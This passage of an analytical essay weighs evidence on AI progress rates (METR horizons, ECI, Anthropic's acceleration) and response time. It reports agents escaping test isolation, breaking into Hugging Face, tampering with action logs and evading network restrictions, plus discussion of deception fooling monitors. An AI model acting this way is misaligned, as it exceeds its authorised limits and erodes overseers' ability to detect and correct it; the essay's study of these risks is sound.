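Time horizons look more dramatic because they grow exponentially. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025 at 60 minutes, and GPT-5 at 214 minutes. It later put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is only about a third of a doubling.

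The trend is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though it became steeper around 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January figures, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies have used reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training budget spends fifty times as much on it without increasing the total, but can make that shift only once.

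Time horizons can't show whether this slowdown has happened, because the tests have become too easy. METR estimates a horizon by assuming that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simplified version of its formula, a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

*h* ÷ (*h* + *t*)

A model with a 16-hour horizon would complete two-thirds of eight-hour tasks, while one with a 32-hour horizon would complete four-fifths. Doubling the horizon therefore adds only about one success on a set of ten such tasks, which could easily be luck. METR needs many tasks longer than the horizon it wants to measure, which are expensive to prepare because they take skilled people days.

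METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours". If a later model had jumped from 20 hours to 200, the test might not have detected the jump. In METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) again warned that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

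### Whether the horizons were levelling off

The same data can support a very different forecast. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models. Such a curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

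They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning:

*h* = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow an S-curve. Growth from data and model size may have been running out when reasoning arrived and kept total ability rising. The estimated inflection points are November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. Mathematically, a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component levels off, and stops growing when the last one does. On this view, exponential growth continues only while researchers keep finding new components.

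The simple S-curve had a much lower average squared error on the past data than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but Ge and colleagues warn that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Their method minimises errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR's minimises errors in the horizons' logarithms. Because their method squares those errors, a 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts ten thousand times as much as a 10% miss on a 1.6-minute one, so a few recent models almost entirely determine the shape of the curve. Unlike Epoch AI, Ge and colleagues also tested the fit on the same data they used to make it.

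Newer models have already exceeded the limit that the simple version predicts. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. METR's values for models from early and late summer suggest a horizon of no more than about three and a half hours at that point, so the curve should level off at seven hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours, came out four days before the date on the paper.

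The two-part version is harder to test, since it predicts a slowdown after June 2026, when the best models had already passed METR's ceiling. The ECI shows no slowdown up to September. But Ge and colleagues offered both curves to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not as forecasts, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible too. Their explanation of the past is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models changed the trend. Whether something else will take over if reasoning levels off remains in dispute, and fitting a curve to old models can't settle that.

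### Why ARC-AGI-3 seemed to jump

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, leading models scored at most 0.5% when it appeared in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. The ECI continued on its usual trend over roughly the same period, although the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone might suggest that AI had suddenly learned to reason about unfamiliar situations in under six months.

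Much of the difference comes from how test scores respond to ability. In the kind of statistical model that Epoch AI used for its mathematics index, a system's chance of answering a question correctly is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a system five units below the difficulty of the question succeeds 0.7% of the time. At three units below, it succeeds 5% of the time, at one unit below 27%, and at one unit above 73%. A steady rise in ability therefore produces a long period near zero, a steep climb, and a long period near 100%.

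If we treat the whole test as one question, this formula converts the ARC-AGI-3 scores to abilities of about −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. Ability rose by 1.1 units a month before July and 1.0 a month after, while the score rose by about 7 percentage points a month before July and 24 a month after. This is only a rough illustration, with three scores from two companies, but it shows how a fast and fairly even rise in ability can look like a sharp acceleration in test scores.

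The choice of test adds to the effect. People tend to create new tests from tasks that existing AI systems fail, so scores start near zero and have room to rise. Developers can then work on the skills a test measures. An index such as the ECI combines tests whose scores rise steeply at different levels of ability, so the combined score rises more smoothly.

The software around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with a setup that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the like-for-like result. If a chart showed the higher figure after Opus 5's score, 37 points of the increase would come from the change of setup.

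ARC-AGI-3 is still informative. A broad index can hide a rapid gain in one dangerous skill because the other tests dilute it. For someone worried about AI hacking, a hacking test is more useful than the ECI, even though its scores will probably look more abrupt.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The closest thing to a jump on a broad index came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, usually called AECI, using internal as well as public tests, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had followed a straight line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the results, estimates from Anthropic's chart that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, announced two months later, about 161.

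At the previous rate of 15.7 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken six months. It took two, so the jump was about four months of progress by AI Impacts' formula. The exact fit makes little difference, since a model 5.8 points above a line that rises 13.6 points a year is about five months ahead.

The "eight months" in the essay's title comes from comparing the slope of an old trend line with that of a new one, which Anthropic drew from a chosen model onwards. If the new line starts at Opus 4.5, progress is 1.86 times as fast as before. If it starts at Opus 4.6, progress is 4.28 times as fast, so two months bring more than eight months of progress at the old rate. Starting closer to Mythos Preview gives that model more influence over the slope, so the higher figure is very weak evidence of how fast later models would improve.

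Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available then hadn't helped them significantly. It gave external reviewers more details but wouldn't publish them. If Anthropic is right, Mythos Preview is an example of a sudden gain without recursive self-improvement, perhaps a small case of the missing insight discussed earlier.

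Others suspected that the jump came from scale. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated that Anthropic had enlarged or improved the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He guessed that Mythos was trained with around 10²⁷ computing operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this amount would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend but could still be above Anthropic's own. Leaked information also suggested that Mythos belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. If so, part of the jump came from comparing models of different sizes.

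The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal tests. Ramez Naam used a Claude model to convert the score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. The essay did not verify his calculation, and reports that at least one other score on his chart didn't match the public figure.

Later models' scores should help decide between these explanations. They would stay a constant distance above the old trend after a one-off step, but move further and further above it after a lasting acceleration. Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were announced nine days apart, yet Opus 4.7 landed back on the old trend. This counts against a general leap across Anthropic's models and fits the idea that Mythos was simply a larger kind of model. But the two were probably in development at the same time, so Opus 4.7 couldn't have benefited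 much from Mythos Preview, and its score is poor evidence about what would happen once researchers had used Mythos for several months.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on those later months comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR's staff study its research for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and the computing power used for training, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and documents about research AI had done by itself. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

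METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

METR's main finding is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the project's staff agreed, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

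The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step at Mythos and no other change in pace, but argues that unreleased internal models rule this out. The newest of these, which METR calls Model 4, finished training in September or October and scored 178.6, according to 新智元's Chinese news article *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026). The best public Claude model the article lists, Opus 5.5, scored 174.5.

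A rough calculation supports thezvi's point. If Anthropic hasn't rescaled its index since April, extending the line through its models up to Opus 4.6 gives a score of about 163 or 164 for October. Model 4 is some 15 points above that, nearly three times Mythos Preview's lead over the same line. If the April increase had been a one-off step, the gap would have stayed the same.

These scores also show how far outsiders' information can lag. The four-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Model 4 equals about three months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, or less than two months at the new one.

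### How firm the doubling is

METR's estimate depends heavily on the method. According to Lorica, different ways of analysing the tests gave accelerations from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the figure to 1.4. The confidence interval starts at 1.5, so it doesn't cover all of the uncertainty from the choice of method.

The fall to 1.4 suggests that some of the doubling is particular to Anthropic. METR suspects that Anthropic's models may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. The AECI also mostly covers tasks whose answers a computer or another model can grade. Research taste, long-term planning and management are harder to grade, and may have improved less.

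The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had increased again shortly before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effects on real work. These points don't cancel out the reasons to think the estimate is too high, but they make it hard to say whether 1.9 is more likely to be too high or too low.

### How much of it comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. Computing power still contributed to Anthropic's progress, but its growth hadn't sped up. METR thought most of the acceleration came from using AI for research, and tentatively put that share at about 80%. If the overall pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution.

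The 80% is a guess about October 2026 only. METR thought that other causes had played a larger role in late 2025, and Anthropic credited people with the advance behind Mythos Preview. An estimate of the feedback loop's strength based on the 1.9-fold acceleration should therefore leave out at least some of the early gains.

Staff surveys are part of the evidence that AI is responsible. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. By the time of METR's assessment, users of the most capable internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These polls are informal. The one about Mythos Preview was an opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and it offered fixed answers and an example that might have influenced people. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier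 survey, saying that it provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small and people have difficulty estimating their own productivity.

Even if the answers were accurate, progress wouldn't speed up as much as productivity, since researchers also need computing power. Anthropic estimated that staff would have to become around 40 times as productive for overall progress to double. Greenblatt thought that fourfold productivity would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19 on Anthropic's figures and about 0.40 on Greenblatt's. Twelvefold productivity would then make progress 1.6 times as fast on Anthropic's figures and 2.7 times on Greenblatt's. METR's 1.9 falls between them, so the survey is consistent with a doubling in the speed of progress but can't establish it.

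The amount of code produced is a more objective measure, though it also has problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before 2025. That assumption is doubtful because AI makes code so easy to produce, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

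People still direct Anthropic's research. METR learned that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, and that AI alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life".

### Bottlenecks and missing evidence

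METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of new algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress within 12 months. These are the bottlenecks that might limit a software explosion. It also saw a significant risk that further progress would cause an even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

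Outsiders can't check this part of the assessment. METR gave Anthropic a roughly 100-page report, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

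Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that a company has the most reason to hide the strongest evidence of a dangerous acceleration.

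The result surprised METR's staff, who had expected diminishing returns and the need for more computing power to make a large acceleration difficult. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A reported doubling is somewhat more credible when it comes from researchers who expected little change than from researchers who had predicted it.

### Anthropic's changing view of its own pace

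Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. One way to meet it is for one year to bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. This also requires that automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference, and that further acceleration is likely if the trend continues. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

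METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration, and calculated that figures in the private version implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't by July.

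On 10 November, in a document for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) stresses that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. On 9 November, the company had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though this judgement was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

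The determination is weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's assessment because it relies on forecasts that Anthropic hasn't published. Zinner points out that the document doesn't identify the future models or specify how much they will speed up progress. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. As of 12 November, the company was still saying that further reports would follow.

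Earlier versions of the same document show how hard it is to notice an acceleration while it is happening. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify one until afterwards, and in November it added that this late recognition had already happened. A change in the pace of research shows up in test scores only after the research has produced a model, so even a company with all the data may notice the change several months late.

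### One company and the whole field

Naam argued in September 2026 that no intelligence explosion was visible in the data, partly because he read the results of OpenAI's tests on real research tasks as flat. The ECI gives his view some support, because the best public models have improved at a roughly constant rate since 2024. If AI were already greatly speeding up research everywhere, one might expect the index to be rising faster by now.

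His argument predates METR's assessment, so he didn't have its data on unreleased models. But METR's findings don't refute all of it, because the ECI trend follows whichever company has the best model, while METR measured how fast one company was improving. A company that starts behind can double its pace as it catches up without changing how fast the leading score rises. If it then takes the lead and keeps that pace, the field's trend will steepen, possibly a year or more after the company sped up.

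Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate would have risen as Anthropic's share of the total increased, even if neither company's growth had sped up.

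Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Combined growth can approach tenfold a year but can't exceed it unless one company grows more than tenfold. Todd asks whether Anthropic can stay near its old growth rate once it earns most of the combined revenue. If it can't, the apparent acceleration will end at that point.

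## How much time gradual and sudden progress leave for a response

The measurements so far favour the gradual picture. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that gradual progress makes waiting safe, because people will see each danger while it is small and correct it. For that to work, five things have to happen:

1. The danger appears in a system too weak to do irreparable harm.
2. Someone notices it.
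3. Someone works out the cause.
4. The people who could fix it have a reason to.
5. The remedy still works on stronger systems.

Smooth progress mainly helps with the first of these steps. The rest depend on monitoring, research, incentives and luck. If each step goes right nine times in ten, all five go right 59% of the time, and if each goes right eight times in ten, all five go right 33% of the time. A failure isn't necessarily final, because another mild incident may give people a second chance. But if a company ignored one warning because a fix would have delayed a product, it has the same reason to ignore the next.

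### The case for expecting enough warning

In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel suggested that not only test scores but also the range of tasks a system can do, how long it acts and its independence from people might grow gradually. He also expected mild cases of AI systems deceiving their designers before extreme ones. If advanced AI had already spread through the economy and politics, he thought, people should have noticed any fundamental safety problem by then, though he didn't think this resolved the issue.

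Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor expect society to have decades to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will spread the way earlier technologies did. Its effects could still be large, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They separate AI methods, the applications people build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each moves at its own speed. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan's example of a method is language models, and his example of an application is an AI code editor. Early adoption would be individuals making simple apps with AI, and full adaptation would be software tailored to each person.

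Narayanan still held this view in 2026. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that many things have to go right before a gain in capability affects the world, so the effects will take decades, "not months or years". Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also gives a reason not to plan too far ahead. They say it would have been useful at the start of the Industrial Revolution to think about what an industrial world might look like, but that beyond some point the effort would have been futile. A reviewer at the law journal Jotwell takes them to mean that new laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature and would aim at the wrong targets, which is close to premise 5.

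Slow adoption gives people time to deal with dangers that arrive through adoption, such as job losses. It helps much less with misuse, because a criminal can use a new model without reorganising a company or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the best-known defenders of the gradual view, accept this distinction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say their argument about jobs depends on slow adoption, while their argument about misuse depends on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They reject the conclusion that acting early achieves little, and want policymakers to invest heavily in resilience now. Otherwise, they warn, governments will be forced into harsher and less effective measures, such as trying to stop the technology from spreading.

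The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that takes very rapid progress seriously, disputes much of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group argues that advanced AI won't spread slowly, that control isn't enough without alignment, and that people should prepare for risks that aren't immediate. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that businesses adopt AI slowly, that gives no protection against a system that its developer is still testing.

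### Concealment

Yudkowsky worries that a system will deceive people by behaving well until it can get away with behaving badly. People would then not notice the problem in time to respond, and the record of incidents would be misleading.

Suppose a company's systems break the rules 1,000 times in a year and its monitors catch 90% of the violations, so it records 900. It retrains the systems, and the next year it records 450. The retraining may have halved violations to 500, with the monitors still catching 90%. Or the systems may still break the rules 1,000 times, but in ways the monitors catch only 45% of the time. To tell which happened, the company would need a check that the systems can't anticipate, or a way to examine their internal reasoning directly.

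Some safety researchers also expect very capable systems to have new kinds of problems that don't appear in weaker systems, even in mild form. Others expect weaker systems to make clumsy attempts at deception first. Those attempts would be valuable warnings, but catching one shows only what monitors can already detect.

### Competition and speed

Even a company that understands a danger may not want to stop and fix it. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If a leading company stops for two weeks while its rivals continue, it falls about 0.6 points behind. If it stops for six months, it falls 7.5 points behind, almost half the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A company can therefore pause briefly without falling far behind, but it could lose its position during a long pause. If the whole industry progressed twice as fast, a company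 would fall twice as far behind during a pause of the same length, though a repair might take just as long.

Smooth progress can also outrun the response when everyone wants to respond. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe this as a gap between two quantities:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI is AI systems' ability to do things with serious consequences, and *C*_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor and stop them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Nobody can measure both on one scale, so Sienicki and Sienicki treat the formula as shorthand. They also point out that a widening gap can be safe if the safeguards started with a large margin, and a constant gap can be dangerous.

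Suppose a danger first appears in a model 15 index points below the level at which it could do irreparable harm. If models improve by 15 points a year, people have 12 months to respond. If they need three months to notice the problem, two to understand it, and four to agree on a remedy and apply it, they finish with three months to spare. If models improve twice as fast, people have six months and finish three months late. No model in this example is much better than the one before it, so premise 2 holds, but premise 3 fails at the faster pace.

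The result also depends on the kind of danger. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect attack and defence to keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, because AI can speed up both. In biology, however, AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time. Faster AI progress would widen that difference even without any sudden jump.

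### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of 2026 partly test premise 3. In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. According to Chan and colleagues, each was supposed to work in isolation. Instead, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

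The following dates come from OpenAI's own reports and, for late September, from the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
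| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run of this kind |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run gets round a network restriction |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much broader pause |
| 28 September | Reports emerge that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |

The danger appeared before it could do irreparable harm, as Garfinkel had predicted, and this was not an isolated case. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. So many early warnings are evidence against the view that AI will look harmless until the day of a catastrophe.

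The victim disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were behind it. METR later investigated and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Activity on that scale inside a test should have been easier to spot than a single agent's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so at least one of those break-ins took about three months to become public.

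People who expect early warnings had hoped to see clumsy concealment like this attempt to tamper with records. Its failure is good news about these agents, but weak evidence of how often more capable ones would fail.

Investigators also learned a good deal about the cause within weeks. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. *AI hype*, an opinion piece in DT Next, instead blames bad security governance at OpenAI. It argues that the models were optimised to solve the test and did so through a security loophole, and that calling them "rogue" excuses the company's engineering. Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different fixes. If the problem was the loophole, OpenAI needed to make its test environments more secure. It also needed to change how it trained the agents if they would look for a way out of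 any environment that stood between them and a good score.

### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI stopped work that mattered to it commercially. In August it paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim about competition, that no company will ever slow down while its rivals continue.

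But these pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model six days after restarting its largest run and less than two months after the attack.

The measures OpenAI took after July also soon proved insufficient. On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an agent in training got round a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, which would also mean the measures were not enough. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) mentions the pause and the July break-in as part of the background to Chan and colleagues' warning.

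The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The tests worked, since they caught the problem before release. But a newer model still had the problem after two months of attention from OpenAI, the company with the most reason to fix it. Chan and colleagues, one of whom is OpenAI's chief scientist, say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee.

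Zvi reports in his weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the time Anthropic listed its shares in November, so the September pause delayed a new flagship by about eight weeks at most. He also reports another rise in cyber incidents that week, but the affected organisations mostly denied being attacked and blamed overloaded systems or hurried repairs. The rise therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI's remedies failed again. Zvi mentions one lasting change: OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded" outside evaluators, who could help it notice problems, something it did badly in July.

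### What governments did

The American government responded mostly with investigations and voluntary agreements. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. In early October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new AI task force. In *AI #189*, Zvi called the choice excellent given the alternatives.

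All of this came within three months of the attack, which is fast for governments, but it gave no American regulator the power to stop a training run. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify what it must report. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running internally, where the rules were weakest. A new law could also take a long time to help. New York passed its RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced models, in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

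The year's record supports the first half of premise 3 fairly well. Dangers appeared early, people noticed them within days or months, and companies acted. The record gives much weaker support to the idea that people then correct the dangers. The incidents mostly involved agents exceeding their limits on computer networks, which keep logs and usually have an owner who complains. Warnings about biological misuse, or about a slow transfer of decisions to AI, might be much less obvious. OpenAI's response also relied on tests, outside investigators and internal safety rules that people had set up before July, and the same warnings would have achieved less without them.

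### If progress suddenly accelerates

Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also doubt that preparation is worthwhile. In a November 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that if AI can set off an explosion once it passes some threshold, somebody will cross that threshold. Halving the pace of progress, he says, would just delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe people could arrange one. He quotes the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that the competitive advantage of advances in automation is so great that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

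Smith argues that alignment research would "immediately be left behind" by sudden progress. Even if AI solved the problem quickly during an explosion, he says, that AI would be superintelligent and would decide on its own alignment. He allows that slowing down might help researchers catch up if progress stays steady, so his claim of futility covers only the explosion. The sceptical argument is that early action is unnecessary if progress is gradual, so someone who accepted both arguments would see no reason to prepare early in either case.

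Work that human researchers do before an explosion could still affect how it goes, though Smith is probably right that they couldn't keep up once it was well under way. People will have trained the systems that start the explosion, using whatever methods exist by then. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. If so, the first systems' aims matter a great deal, and people can influence those aims only before the explosion starts.

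The extra years could then matter more than Smith suggests. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a method good enough to make those first systems safe. Moving the explosion from 2032 to 2037 would give them eleven years instead of six and raise their chance of success from 47% to 69%. If the yearly chance is only 1%, the same delay raises their chance of success from about 6% to 10%. Smith calls a few extra years "small potatoes", but how much they help depends on how hard alignment is, and he doesn't address this in his argument.

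His argument about steady progress is stronger. In three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If ordinary progress continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He therefore doubts that an explosion would be more dangerous than current progress, or even distinguishable from it.

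### Preparing before the acceleration

Chan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of an explosion. They argue that because progress would then outpace normal policymaking, governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives. The group of more than twenty includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They consider an explosion uncertain, and list the same bottlenecks as the growth models.

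In their own model, they assume that AI does all AI research and use estimates of the returns to research from three areas of the field. The first doubling of software quality then takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

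The first four doublings take more than twelve of those 17 months, and the other five take less than five months. If a government began writing a law when AI first took over all the research, and needed as long as New York did to bring it into force, more than half of the doublings would still be to come, with only about four months left for them. A government with the law already in place could use it from the beginning. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, so a real explosion might be slower. It could also start faster, since AI will already have accelerated research before full automation.

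Human oversight would also become harder because there could be far more AI researchers than people to oversee them. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million). Each member of a staff of 5,000 would then have to oversee 4,000 AI researchers. In July, OpenAI failed to notice in time what 1,200 agents were doing.

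The group proposes that governments do three things. First, they should find out how far companies have automated their research, through standard reports and possibly auditors who work inside the companies, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. Second, they should develop ways to control the pace of progress, such as limits on how much capability may rise in a given period, tools for verifying international agreements, and arrangements with data centres to stop particular research projects. Third, they should prepare society for the effects, with emergency plans and safeguards against anyone using AI to seize power. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

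William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people could leave some problems for aligned superintelligent AI to solve, but that others can't wait, because they arise before such help exists or because the opportunity to deal with them ends early. For example, a rule about who may control the most powerful systems would be much easier to agree on before anybody controls one.

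None of this shows that the measures would work. Chan and colleagues recommend running some automated research in isolated environments, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A barrier that has never been tested against a capable system may have holes nobody knows about. Companies can look for those holes with the agents they have now, while they can still stop and investigate an escape, but they might not get the chance during an intelligence explosion.

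## Whether anyone has steered a great technological change in advance

Preparing for advanced AI makes sense only if people can influence a technology before its main effects arrive. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned against assuming they can just because the effects will be large. Electricity, steel and the steam engine changed almost everything, but he found it very hard to imagine what anyone could have done early on to have a lasting and foreseeably good effect.

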